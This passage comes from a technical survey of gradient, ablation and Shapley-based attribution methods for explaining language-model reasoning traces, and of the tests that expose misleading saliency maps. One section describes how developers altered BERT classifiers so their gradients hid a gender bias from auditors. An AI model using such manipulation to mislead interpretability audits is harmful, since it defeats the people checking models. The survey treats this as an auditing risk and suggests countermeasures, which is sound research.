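*DeltaTrace* avoids absorption without any hops. It runs the model on the real prompt and the masked one with the same response, so the reasoning tokens score exactly zero and the prompt tokens' scores add up to the whole change in log-probability. Integrated gradients have the same property if the baseline blanks only the question. If the target is the answer alone, the change may be very small, because the trace still contains the result. Targeting the whole response avoids this problem.

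*DeltaTrace* reused the 1,243 examples released with FlashTrace. With Qwen3-8B, its method had the lowest RISE on 10 of 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. It did worse than FlashTrace when the model had to look up eight separate items, with a RISE of 0.429 against 0.352. On Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces some attention layers with a recurrent memory, it had a lower RISE than FlashTrace on 9 tasks and a lower MAS on 12. The two methods took about the same time on 16 test examples, with totals of 11.4 seconds for DeltaTrace and 12.2 for one-hop FlashTrace.

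The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The last two columns give recovery on one version of variable tracking, first when the ranking covers the whole prompt, then when it covers only the passage.

| Method | RISE, MATH | RISE, MoreHopQA | Recovery, whole prompt | Recovery, passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking sentences | 0.380 | 0.249 | 6% | 27% |
| AttnLRP | 0.368 | 0.286 | 21% | 83% |
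| IFR | 0.354 | 0.146 | 14% | 81% |
| FlashTrace | 0.349 | 0.128 | 70% | 72% |
| *DeltaTrace* | 0.232 | 0.070 | – | 94% |

FlashTrace's large lead in recovery disappears when the ranking covers only the passage, even with three hops. It averaged 77% across the four versions of the task, compared with 79% for both AttnLRP and IFR and 88% for *DeltaTrace*. Recursion may help mainly by moving score away from instructions and other generic parts of the prompt, so someone who already knows which part of the prompt contains the evidence may not need it.

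The deletion tests somewhat favour *DeltaTrace*, because they mask tokens with the same end-of-text token that the method uses and measure the same log-probability that it divides up. The comparisons also leave out gradient times input and integrated gradients, so they don't show whether finite slopes work better than ordinary gradients.

Tracing more paths may matter more when evidence reaches the answer through many weak connections. *Tracing the Evidence* presents VTRACE, a method for models that reason about images. Like FlashTrace, it uses attention contributions instead of gradients, and like CAGE, it adds up all paths with a matrix inverse. In one example, the answer depended on an officer's cap. The relevant image patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct influence, 51st along the strongest path and 2nd when all paths were added up. Across six benchmarks, leaving out the indirect paths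 worsened the average RISE from 0.187 to 0.273 when image and text tokens shared one ranking, and from 0.327 to 0.362 for image patches alone. VTRACE scores every token pair once and reuses the matrix, so explaining all generated tokens instead of one passage raised the median time only from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds.

### Gradients through sampled traces

All these methods explain a trace the model has already written. They may show which words in the question made that trace likely, but not whether other traces would have led to the same answer. Finding that out requires the derivative of the average outcome over all the traces the model might write.

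As shown earlier, a fixed trace omits the part of this derivative that describes how a token changes what the model writes next:

$$\sum_r P(a \mid c, r)\, \frac{\partial P(r \mid c)}{\partial c}$$

Nobody can add up every possible trace $r$. But since $\partial P = P\, \partial \log P$, the sum is equal to an average over traces drawn from the model, which one can estimate by sampling. Let $R$ be a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $y$ be a sampled response, including its reasoning. For the vector $c$ of a question token,

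$$\nabla_c\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - b) \sum_t \nabla_c \log P(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})\right]$$

This is the score-function estimator from reinforcement learning, where "score" means the derivative of a log-probability, not a saliency score. Reinforcement learning uses it to update a model's weights, but here we keep the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the token's vector. The constant $b$ is usually the average reward. Subtracting it leaves the expected result unchanged, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples.

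One samples many responses to the same question and checks each answer. For each one, a single backward pass from the log-probability of the full response gives a gradient for every question token. The average of these gradients, weighted by $R - b$, estimates how each token affects the chance of success. To score a token inside a trace, one keeps the text through that token and samples only the rest. The reward doesn't need to be differentiable, so it could also be the response's length or a judge's rating.

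The main problem is variance, because every sampled token adds a term to the sum, even if it has nothing to do with the answer. Suppose the true derivative is 0.09, the model succeeds 90% of the time, and a response has 4,000 tokens whose terms are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise in the sum then has a variance of $4000 \times 0.05^2 = 10$. Reducing the standard error to 0.03, a third of the true value, takes about 10,000 responses with $b = 0$ and about 1,000 with $b = 0.9$. The number of responses needed grows in proportion to their length. If every sampled answer is correct, $R - b$ is zero, and so is the estimate for every token.

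*From Outcome to Representation* (2026) combines this estimator with the path used in integrated gradients. The resulting method, Integrated Policy Gradient, scores neurons and learned features inside the model, not tokens of a trace. Li, Zhang and colleagues average the scores over a set of questions, which reduces the noise but isn't possible for a token that occurs in only one question.

To check the scores, they set groups of neurons to zero and measured the effect on the outcome. The top 5% of neurons in this test had an average overlap with the method's own top 5% of 0.305 in one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.246 in another. Ordinary integrated gradients and AttnLRP had overlaps between 0.06 and 0.09, close to the 0.064 for random selection. Switching off the top-ranked features lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, compared with 59.8% when random features were switched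 off. Performance on a test of general instructions fell by about one point.

These results suggest that the outcome-based gradient contains information that a gradient on a fixed trace lacks, though an overlap of 0.3 still leaves most of the top neurons unmatched. Tokens may be harder to score than neurons. Changing one word can lead a model to a completely different line of reasoning, so a derivative for a tiny change to the word's vector may not predict the effect of replacing it well. Sampling new traces with the word replaced measures that effect directly, but each replacement needs its own set of samples, whereas one set gives gradient estimates for every token in the question.

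## How saliency maps mislead and quick tests that show it

Much of the general evidence against saliency maps dates from 2017 to 2022 and comes from image classifiers and small text models. It still matters for reasoning traces, where a wrong map is harder to spot than it is on a photograph.

Judging a saliency map by whether it makes sense to a reader is a poor check. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out, from the text alone, the steps that mattered under resampling. Capable models beat a baseline that reflects only how common such steps are, but fell well short of the best score that the noisy measurements allow. Training a model for the task helped a lot on traces with wrong answers and much less on traces with correct ones. A human reader also has only the text, so a map that matches the reader's expectations is only weakly supported by that match.

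### Maps that survive random weights

A saliency map that explains what a model has learned should change when the model loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using networks for handwritten digits, clothing and photographs. They replaced the weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels.

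Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map even when all the weights were random. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in a photograph remained visible after many layers had been randomized. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute scores, but for signed scores it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because both methods multiply the gradients by the input, which keeps the bird's shape visible even when the gradients are random.

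Something similar can happen with text. If $g_i$ were a random vector of the same length for every token, the typical size of $g_i \cdot x_i$ would be proportional to the length of $x_i$, so a map of absolute scores would mostly show which tokens have long vectors. This is a concern for methods that take absolute values before adding up the scores in a step, as Wang, Liu and Ren do with integrated gradients. Taking absolute values discards the signs, which were the part that responded to the weights in the image tests.

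*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of tasks biased these tests. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a map may correctly highlight it for both the trained network and the random one. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the object from a particular group. Guided backpropagation passed, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the untrained ones. The plain gradient also passed. They agree that a method that ignores the model is useless for debugging, but conclude that these tests may be too weak to choose between methods.

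Step length is a confound specific to reasoning traces. Summing the absolute scores of a step's tokens favours long steps in almost any network, so a trained and a random model can rank the steps similarly for reasons unrelated to their weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. For neural networks, the paper recommends repeating the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the model. Let $T$ measure how good the explanation is for the real model, and $T_b$ how good it is for copy $b$. For saliency, $T$ could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions. The p-value is

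$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$. The paper demonstrates the test on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors. Probes detected sentiment well above chance in every layer of a trained BERT model, but they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies, so beating chance is too low a standard.

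Accurate scores can also fail the test. A method that predicted every intervention perfectly would have $T = T_b = 1$ for every copy, so $\hat{p}$ would be 1. A high p-value therefore means that the agreement between scores and interventions isn't evidence of anything the model learned in training.

### Maps that depend on how the input is encoded

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two digit classifiers that give the same output for every image. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other takes the same images shifted to the range −1 to 0, with its first-layer biases adjusted to cancel the shift. Their gradients are identical, but gradient times input gives different maps for the two classifiers, as do integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Using a black image as the baseline makes the integrated-gradients maps match,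 because black shifts along with the other pixels. But when the inputs were shifted by a chequered pattern instead, the maps changed for every integrated-gradients baseline tested. The researchers could also choose a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map.

Gradient times input implicitly compares the input with zero, so the score depends on how the input is encoded. For example, if $f(x) = 2x$ and the input is $x = 1$, the score is 2. If we encode the input as $u = x - 1$, the same function becomes $2u + 2$ and the same input becomes $u = 0$, so the score is 0. Both scores are correct for their own baselines. The first compares the input with $x = 0$, and the second compares it with $u = 0$, which is the input itself. The scores mislead mainly because the baseline is unstated.

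GPT-2 has this freedom too. It adds a learned position vector to each token vector, so adding a fixed vector $m$ to every token vector and subtracting $m$ from every position vector leaves each sum unchanged. GPT-2 also uses its token vectors to compute the logits, but the shift changes all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. But gradient times input changes by $g_i \cdot m$ at every token. Integrated gradients change with a zero baseline, but not with a padding or mean-token baseline, because those vectors also shift by $m$. Many newer models encode position inside the attention layers, so they lack this particular freedom.

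A model's internal weights can also be changed without changing its output. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplied the query weights of an attention head by a constant and divided its key weights by the same constant, which leaves the attention scores unchanged but rescales the gradients of the weights. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions, but gradient-based pruning removed different heads from each. Afterward, one version was 94.8% accurate and the other 50.9%.

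Kim notes that gradients with respect to the input don't change under such rewriting, but gradients at internal states can. For example, some compression tools rotate a model's internal vectors and adjust the weights to compensate. Rotation preserves Euclidean lengths and inner products, so the gradient's L2 norm and gradient times input stay the same. The L1 norm, which Zhuang uses to prune traces, can change. Rotating the gradient $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$, which raises its L1 norm from 1 to about 1.41.

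### Gradients that someone has manipulated

A developer can also make gradients misleading on purpose. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues altered BERT-based text classifiers so that their gradients pointed to the first word of the input or to common words such as "the" (*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, 2020). The altered models made the same predictions as the originals on 99% of examples in a sentiment task and 98% in a logical entailment task. In a classifier with a strong gender bias, the alteration moved the gradient scores away from gendered pronouns, which hid the bias from anyone who relied on the saliency map.

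The manipulation works because a gradient measures slope, and a function can be steep without changing much. Adding $0.001 \sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1. Integrated gradients average out most of this ripple and were the most resistant method in these tests, though a stronger version of the manipulation affected them too.

These experiments required control of the model's weights, and they don't show that ordinary training produces the same effect. They matter most to an auditor who receives a model from someone with an interest in the result. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible, and they note that misleading gradients don't affect methods based only on the model's outputs.

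### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores can be useless for predicting how a model reacts to nearby inputs even when they have two desirable properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness is the guarantee described earlier that the scores add up to the change from the baseline. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients have both properties.

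With a single input, completeness alone shows the problem. Take $f(x) = x$ and $h(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. Both functions rise from 0 to 1, so completeness requires the input to score 1 in both cases. But at $x = 1$ the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $h$ is −1, so a small increase in the input raises $f$ and lowers $h$.

The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. Suppose someone uses only the score to decide whether a model's output rises or falls near the real input. Let the specificity be the worst-case rate at which this test recognises rising models, and the sensitivity the worst-case rate at which it recognises falling ones. Then

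$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

which is no better than a coin flip. The result needs two assumptions. The baseline must include points outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to include ones that behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks satisfy the second assumption.

This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found errors in the average case. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, the score had the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on eight datasets and tested whether the scores could predict the effect of small changes to one input. Integrated gradients and a related method called SHAP performed close to chance. Plain gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images all the methods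 performed close to chance.

Despite the theorem, the plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of small enough changes, and the theorem need not apply to simple models. One can also run the model repeatedly with the change of interest, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The theorem also doesn't cover the full move from the input to the baseline. In the example above, that move lowers both outputs by 1, exactly as the score predicts. With many tokens, though, only the sum of the scores is guaranteed to match the change in output.

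*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions if some features are correlated. It also proves a positive result for scoring groups of features, which gives some support to scoring whole reasoning steps. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a linear function of another. The proof relies on there being equally good models that rank the features differently, so the result seems to matter more to someone who retrains a model than to someone studying a single fixed one.

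### Stable scores for wrong answers

The early study of chain-of-thought prompting by Wu and colleagues shows how easily one can mistake stability for accuracy. They tested the six-billion-parameter GPT-J and the smaller GPT-Neo and GPT-2 XL. Each model answered 50 questions from each of four sets, which covered film-review sentiment, coins that people may or may not flip, school mathematics (GSM8K) and common sense. The prompts contained eight examples, with either short explanations or answers alone.

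The group marked the relevant words in each question by hand, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem. They scored those words with gradient times input and with the L1 gradient norm. They applied each score to two targets, the answer token alone and the difference between it and a rival answer, which made four scoring methods.

They expected the explanations to raise the scores of the relevant words, but in GPT-J the scores fell on all four sets with all four methods. They suggest that the longer text spreads the score over more tokens, which fits the absorption seen in later work.

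The scores did become more stable when the prompts contained explanations. The group rewrote the coin and mathematics questions with the same vocabulary but a different sentence structure. Average scores changed much less with explanations than without them, except for GPT-Neo on the coin questions. GPT-J's scores also varied less across 20 sampled responses to the same question.

This stability doesn't show that the scores or the model's answers are right. A map that always gave the last step the highest score would be perfectly stable under rephrasing, whatever the model did. GPT-J solved only two of the 50 original mathematics problems with explanations and one without, so the stable scores there were mostly for wrong answers. Some of the stability may also come from the scale of the scores, because the comparisons used absolute scores, and halving every score also halves the spread.

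### Tests for a long trace

Each of these failures suggests a test that one can run on a single trace.

| Test | Worrying result | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | The steps keep much the same order | Long steps rank high in any network |
| Rephrase the question | The order changes, but the answer's probability doesn't | The trace quotes the old wording |
| Change the baseline | Different steps come out on top | The baselines remove different information |
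| Use more integration steps | The order is still changing at 250 steps | None, because the integral has not converged |
| Compare methods | Two estimates of the same effect disagree | One of them suffers more from saturation |
| Compare with position, length and token frequency | These predict the scores as well as another saliency method does | Late steps may really matter most |

In the weight-randomisation test, the text and target stay fixed while the transformer layers are reset, first with the token vectors left as they are and then with those reset too. The first version shows how much of the map comes from the token vectors alone. A random model gives the correct answer a tiny probability, so the comparison should use the rankings of the scores, not their sizes. Repeating the comparison with the mean score per token reduces the effect of step length, and it also helps to check signed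 and absolute scores separately.

The rephrasing test changes the question's sentence structure, keeps its numbers and key terms, and places the original trace after the new question. A second edit changes the problem itself, such as turning 17 × 24 into 17 × 34. This edit should change the saliency scores more than the rephrasing does. If both change the scores equally, the map may mainly reflect surface wording. If neither has any effect, the answer may depend on the trace alone.

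Gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero. One can test how much this baseline matters without another backward pass by computing both $g_i \cdot x_i$ and $g_i \cdot (x_i - m)$ from the same gradient, where $m$ is the mean token vector. For integrated gradients, one can compare a padding baseline with a mean-token baseline, and 50 steps with 250. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues found that the number of steps made little difference in their classifiers, but those classifiers processed short texts.

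Spearman's rank correlation is a convenient way to compare two maps of the same $n$ steps. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of step $i$ and there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones have a correlation of about 0. With 144 steps, the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so a correlation of 0.2 is probably not due to chance. It's still a poor match, since one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the other. If you plan to use only the top ten steps, it also helps to count how many of them the two maps share.

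Some disagreement between methods is normal. Wu and colleagues got very different values from their methods, but a gradient norm and a signed score measure different things. Disagreement between gradient times input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline is more worrying, because both estimate the input's effect relative to zero. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, because methods that use the same gradients can share errors.

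Position can also create false agreement. Suppose two methods, $a$ and $b$, have a rank correlation of 0.7 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with the position $p$ of the steps in the trace. The partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains after allowing for position:

$$\rho_{ab \cdot p} = \frac{\rho_{ab} - \rho_{ap}\,\rho_{bp}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{ap}^2)(1 - \rho_{bp}^2)}} = \frac{0.7 - 0.64}{0.36} \approx 0.17$$

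Nearly all of the apparent agreement arose because both methods score late steps higher. The same formula works for step length and, for single tokens, for frequency and the length of the token's vector.

### Punctuation and line breaks

Commas, full stops and line breaks sometimes rank near the top of a saliency map. This can be an artefact, because the token may have an unusually long vector, or the model's output may be very sensitive to tiny changes in the token without depending on it much. The token may also affect only the formatting of the answer.

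The score can also reflect information the model uses. In "17 × 4 = 68.", attention can copy the result to the full stop's position, and later positions can read it from there. Patching results from Im and colleagues suggest that some filler tokens do carry information this way. Even scores at the embeddings can reflect this, because changing a full stop's embedding can change what attention copies to its position.

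A large gradient is compatible with both explanations, so only an intervention can distinguish them. Replacing the full stop with a semicolon tests whether the character itself matters. Running the model on "17 × 4 = 58." and copying the internal vector at that full stop into the original run tests whether the position stores the number. If the model then becomes more likely to write 58 in the next step, the position stores the number.

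If nothing changes, the position may still hold a copy, because the model can also read the number from the digits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a minimal case where the output is 1 if either of two copies of an input is 1. As with the duplicated steps in the toy target $a + b - ab$, setting one copy to 0 has no effect while the other is still 1. But when both copies are 0, setting one to 1 changes the output. Blanking a vector can therefore miss a connection that writing a different value into it would reveal.

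## Checking scores by deleting or patching parts of a fixed trace

A saliency score estimates the effect of changing part of a trace, so the most direct check is to make the change and measure the effect. On a fixed trace, this takes one forward pass per token or step.

### The procedure

1. Split the trace into units, choose a target $F$ and score every unit.
2. Ablate one unit at a time, run the model over what remains, and record the drop in the target, $\Delta_i = F(\text{full trace}) - F(\text{trace without unit } i)$.
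3. Compute the rank correlation between the scores and the drops within each trace.
4. Repeat step 3 with simple controls in place of the scores, such as position, length and random numbers.
5. Average each correlation over many traces and compare.

A drop is negative when the model does better without the unit. Signed scores should predict $\Delta_i$ itself, while a gradient norm can only predict its size, $|\Delta_i|$.

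Pooling the steps of many traces into one correlation is risky. In traces where the model is confident, saturation shrinks both the scores and the drops, so the pooled correlation can be high even if the scores are useless for ranking steps within any one trace.

Here are invented figures for a trace of six steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
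| Drop after ablation | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The gradient scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the drops, but step position has a correlation of 0.94, so ranking later steps higher would have predicted the drops better than the gradients did.

Very small drops in the answer's log-probability can also distort a ranking. When that log-probability is close to zero, most ablations change it by less than the rounding error of 16-bit arithmetic. Running the unchanged trace twice with different batch sizes gives a rough estimate of that error.

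### Ways to take out a step

| Ablation | What it does | What is unusual for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes the tokens and closes the gap | Later text may use results that no longer appear anywhere |
| Padding | Puts filler tokens in their place | The model rarely saw such text in training |
| Attention masking | Stops later positions from reading the step | The numbering of positions has a gap |
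| Zeroing | Sets the step's vectors to zero at some layer | No ordinary token has a zero vector |

All four methods put the model in an unfamiliar state. In the trace for 17 × 24, deleting "17 × 4 = 68" leaves the line "340 + 68 = 408", which now uses 68 without deriving it. The probability of the answer may then fall either because the model has lost information or because the text no longer makes sense. Ablating a step of similar length that carries no information, such as "Let me think about this", estimates the effect of the disruption alone.

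The methods also differ in how much they remove. Preventing later positions from attending to a step in any layer has the same effect as deleting it, except that the later tokens keep their old positions. Zeroing a step's vectors at layer 15 removes less, because later positions may already have attended to the step in the first 14 layers. Masking attention in only one layer removes even less, because later positions can still attend to the step in all the other layers. Wei and colleagues tried single-layer masking as a shortcut, passing the result through a small network instead of the remaining layers. In their main test on GSM8K, the basic version scored less than half as well as deleting steps and running the whole model.

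A score should be compared with the ablation whose effect it estimates. Gradient times input estimates the effect of zeroing an input vector, while integrated gradients from a padding baseline divide the effect of replacing all the tokens with padding at once. These scores may therefore agree poorly with deletion because deletion is a different intervention. The tests of MIST avoided this problem by zeroing the same vectors in the estimate and in the exact measurement.

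The choice of ablation may matter less for whole steps. Nikankin and colleagues altered single steps in four ways, and the outcomes were highly correlated. However, deletion and filler text generally disturbed the internal vectors of later steps more than paraphrases and averaged activations did.

### Integrated gradients and ablated edits

In October 2026, Im and colleagues published one of the few direct comparisons on reasoning traces. As described earlier, they ran a fixed response under prompts with and without a suggestion. They trained a small network to add a vector, called an edit, to the residual stream just after the middle layer at every position. The edits bring the next-token distributions under one prompt closer to those under the other.

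Integrated gradients divide the improvement among the positions, using 16 steps from no edits to full edits. To check the scores, Im's group set one edit to zero, kept the others and reran the later layers. This ablation changes the computation less than most do, because removing an edit returns its position to the vector the model had computed.

For each response, they tested the five positions with the largest absolute scores and five random ones. The table gives the median Spearman correlation between each measure and the effect of the ablation.

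| Measure | Gemma-4-E4B-it | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Integrated gradients clearly did better than edit size alone, so they don't just show where the edits are largest. RelP runs a single backward pass on the unedited model, using modified rules much like those of AttnLRP. It may have done poorly because one gradient at the start of the path predicts the effect of a full edit poorly, or because of the modified rules.

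The choice of positions makes the correlations hard to interpret. If the five top positions all had positive scores and larger effects than the five random ones, the correlation would average 0.76 even if the scores were useless for ordering positions within either group. The values of 0.58 and 0.68 could therefore come from scores that identify a few important positions but are little help in ordering the rest. Im's group also tested every position in ten responses per model and found lower correlations. They suspect that most positions score so low that their order is mostly noise.

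These scores measure how much the edit at each position helps to imitate the effect of the suggestion, not the effect of deleting the token there. For the DeepSeek model, the edits closed only 47.8% of the gap between the two sets of distributions, measured by KL divergence.

Im's group then tested the unedited model with activation patching. The highest scores were mainly on the question at the end of the prompt and on filler tokens such as line breaks. The group copied the internal vectors at these positions from the run with one prompt into the run with the other, and measured how much of the gap this closed. Patching only the filler tokens closed 11.4% in Gemma, and patching only the question closed 11.3% in DeepSeek. Patching both closed 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Across these tests, patching the chosen positions closed about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the gap as patching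 the same number of random positions.

This is good evidence that the maps highlighted the right kinds of token, and it doesn't depend on the trained edits. But it doesn't test the scores of individual tokens, and more than 80% of the suggestion's effect remained after patching.

### Removing steps until the answer is lost

In an April 2026 paper, Nikankin and colleagues compared whole rankings by removing steps. They looked for the core, the smallest set of steps that still leads the model to the correct answer. A better ranking should lead to a smaller core.

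Their gradient method starts from a matrix of influences between steps:

$$I(s_i, s_j) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \sum_{t \in s_j} P_t}{\partial E_{s_i}} \right\rVert$$

Here $E_{s_i}$ contains the embeddings of an earlier step and $P_t$ is the probability of token $t$ in a later one. The search has two stages:

1. Start from the last step, which must stay. Add the earlier steps with the most influence on it until they hold 10% of the total influence, then do the same for each added step. If the selected steps don't lead to the answer, try again with 20%, and so on.
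2. Rank the selected steps by their average influence on later steps. Try to remove them one at a time, weakest first, and restore any step whose removal fails. Retry the failures after each successful removal, until no remaining step can go.

A shortened trace must pass two tests. At least four of five sampled answers must be correct, and the text must remain fairly natural for the model. The second test uses perplexity (PPL), which is higher when the model finds a text more surprising:

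$$\text{Attainability} = 1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(\text{kept steps}) - \text{PPL}(\text{full trace})}{\text{PPL}(\text{answer alone}) - \text{PPL}(\text{full trace})}$$

The naturalness value is 1 if the kept steps are as natural as the full trace, and 0 if they are as surprising as the answer placed straight after the question. Nikankin et al. require a value of at least 0.8. This requirement addresses the problem of unfamiliar text, but raising the threshold to 0.99 produced larger cores, which included steps that served only to keep the text natural.

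They compared the gradient method with removing steps in random order and with the judgement of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the trace. The table shows the average size of the core, as a percentage of the number of steps at the start of the search, on MATH-500 and on HARP, a larger set of mathematics problems.

| Model | HARP: gradient | Random | Judge | MATH-500: gradient | Random | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
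| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

The gradient method beat the judge in every comparison, by about 9 to 16 points. But the random order also beat the judge every time, so these gaps are stronger evidence that the judge did poorly than that the gradient method did well. The gradient method beat the random order by only 1.7 to 4.0 points, except for OLMo-3 on HARP, where the random order did better by 2.2 points.

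The margin is small partly because the search continues until it can't remove any single step, so even a bad order leaves a fairly small core.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking, because the two methods delete steps differently. The gradient method first discards a whole group of steps at once, while the random method removes every step individually. Discarding a group may succeed where single removals fail, for example if deleting half of a digression makes the text incoherent but deleting all of it does not. But the random method makes many more attempts, and some succeed by luck. A shortened trace with a true success rate of 60% will produce at least four correct answers out of five about a third of the time. A fairer test would give both methods the same first stage, or none.

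The type of gradient score made little difference, so it would be hard to choose one from these results. For the 14-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the three types differed by about 3 points at most. Only 121 problems remained after filtering, and the standard deviation across problems was about 14 points, so each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

Nikankin's group also trained classifiers on the internal vectors of each step to predict whether the step was important. The classifiers were 75% to 83% accurate when the labels came from random removal, roughly the same as with gradient-based labels. The signal they found in the model therefore doesn't depend on the gradient ranking.

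### Redundancy and removing steps in combination

Deleting one step at a time has no measurable effect when either of two steps is enough on its own, as with the toy target $a + b - ab$ or a trace that calculates 17 × 4 twice. If a saliency method gives such steps high scores, the low correlation between its scores and the effects of single deletions comes from a flaw in the deletion test.

Greedy removal only partly handles this case. After it removes one calculation, the other becomes necessary and stays in the core. The order of removal determines which one stays, even though the two were equally useful.

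A fuller test removes combinations of steps. There are 10,296 pairs in a trace of 144 sentences, and far too many larger combinations to try them all. ContextCite, an earlier method from Cohen-Wang's group, samples random combinations and fits a linear model to the results:

$$F(v) \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if step $i$ is present and 0 if absent, and the weight $w_i$ is the step's score. The fit penalises large weights, so most of them become zero. For the target $a + b - ab$, an unpenalised fit to all four combinations gives each step a weight of ½, whereas deleting one step at a time gives each a score of 0. The same fit also gives each step ½ when the answer needs both, as integrated gradients do. Separating the two cases requires an interaction term, $v_a v_b$.

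Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Counts?*, applied ContextCite to traces in five languages, with 32 ablations per trace. The traces came from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solving translated school mathematics problems. In every language, the last step before the answer most often had the highest score. Scores rose more steeply towards the end in wrong solutions than in correct ones for English, German and Bengali, but not for French or Chinese. The Bengali result means little because those traces averaged about one step.

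Ferrao's group also computed gradient saliency for eight questions each in English, French and German, and saw the same rise towards the end. This is weak evidence that the two methods agree, because any two methods that give late steps higher scores would show this rise, and they didn't compare the scores step by step. The model also gave every correct answer a probability of 1 to the precision shown, so the gradients were presumably tiny before the software rescaled them.

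Shapley values are a more systematic way to share credit. They add the units in every possible order and average the change that each unit makes when it arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every subset $S$ of the $n$ units that excludes $i$. *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, a forum post from 2023, motivates the method with a model that reads a number from three places and takes the most common value. Changing one copy has no effect, but Shapley values give each copy a third of the credit.

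The post applied this to the numbers in a short trace, replacing digits with underscores. Credit was more spread out in more capable models. The average entropy of the scores was 0.80 for the oldest model and 1.13 for GPT-4, equivalent to even splits over about 2.2 and 3.1 earlier numbers, respectively. This would mean single deletions miss more as models improve, but the figures come from one example.

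The exact calculation needs a run for every subset, which is over a million runs for 20 numbers. Sampling random orders needs far fewer. Each order takes about $n$ runs and gives one estimate for every unit, so 100 orders of 144 sentences take about 14,400 forward passes. *SalaMAnder*, by Xin, Shen and colleagues, introduces a more efficient sampling scheme to score mathematical expressions in chain-of-thought prompts with worked examples.

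Removing many steps at once makes the input even less familiar to the model. A random combination leaves out about half of the steps on average, and a long trace with half its sentences missing may be close to nonsense. A reader of the Shapley post objected that the method treats the units as if they could arrive in any order, although text has a fixed order.

AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, stays closer to the original trace. It removes one unit of the question or the response at a time, then fits a linear model to predict the average log-probability of each later step. With single removals and no regularization penalty, the model fits the data exactly, so each weight equals the drop in log-probability from removing that unit. The regression adds information only when the data include removals of several units at once.

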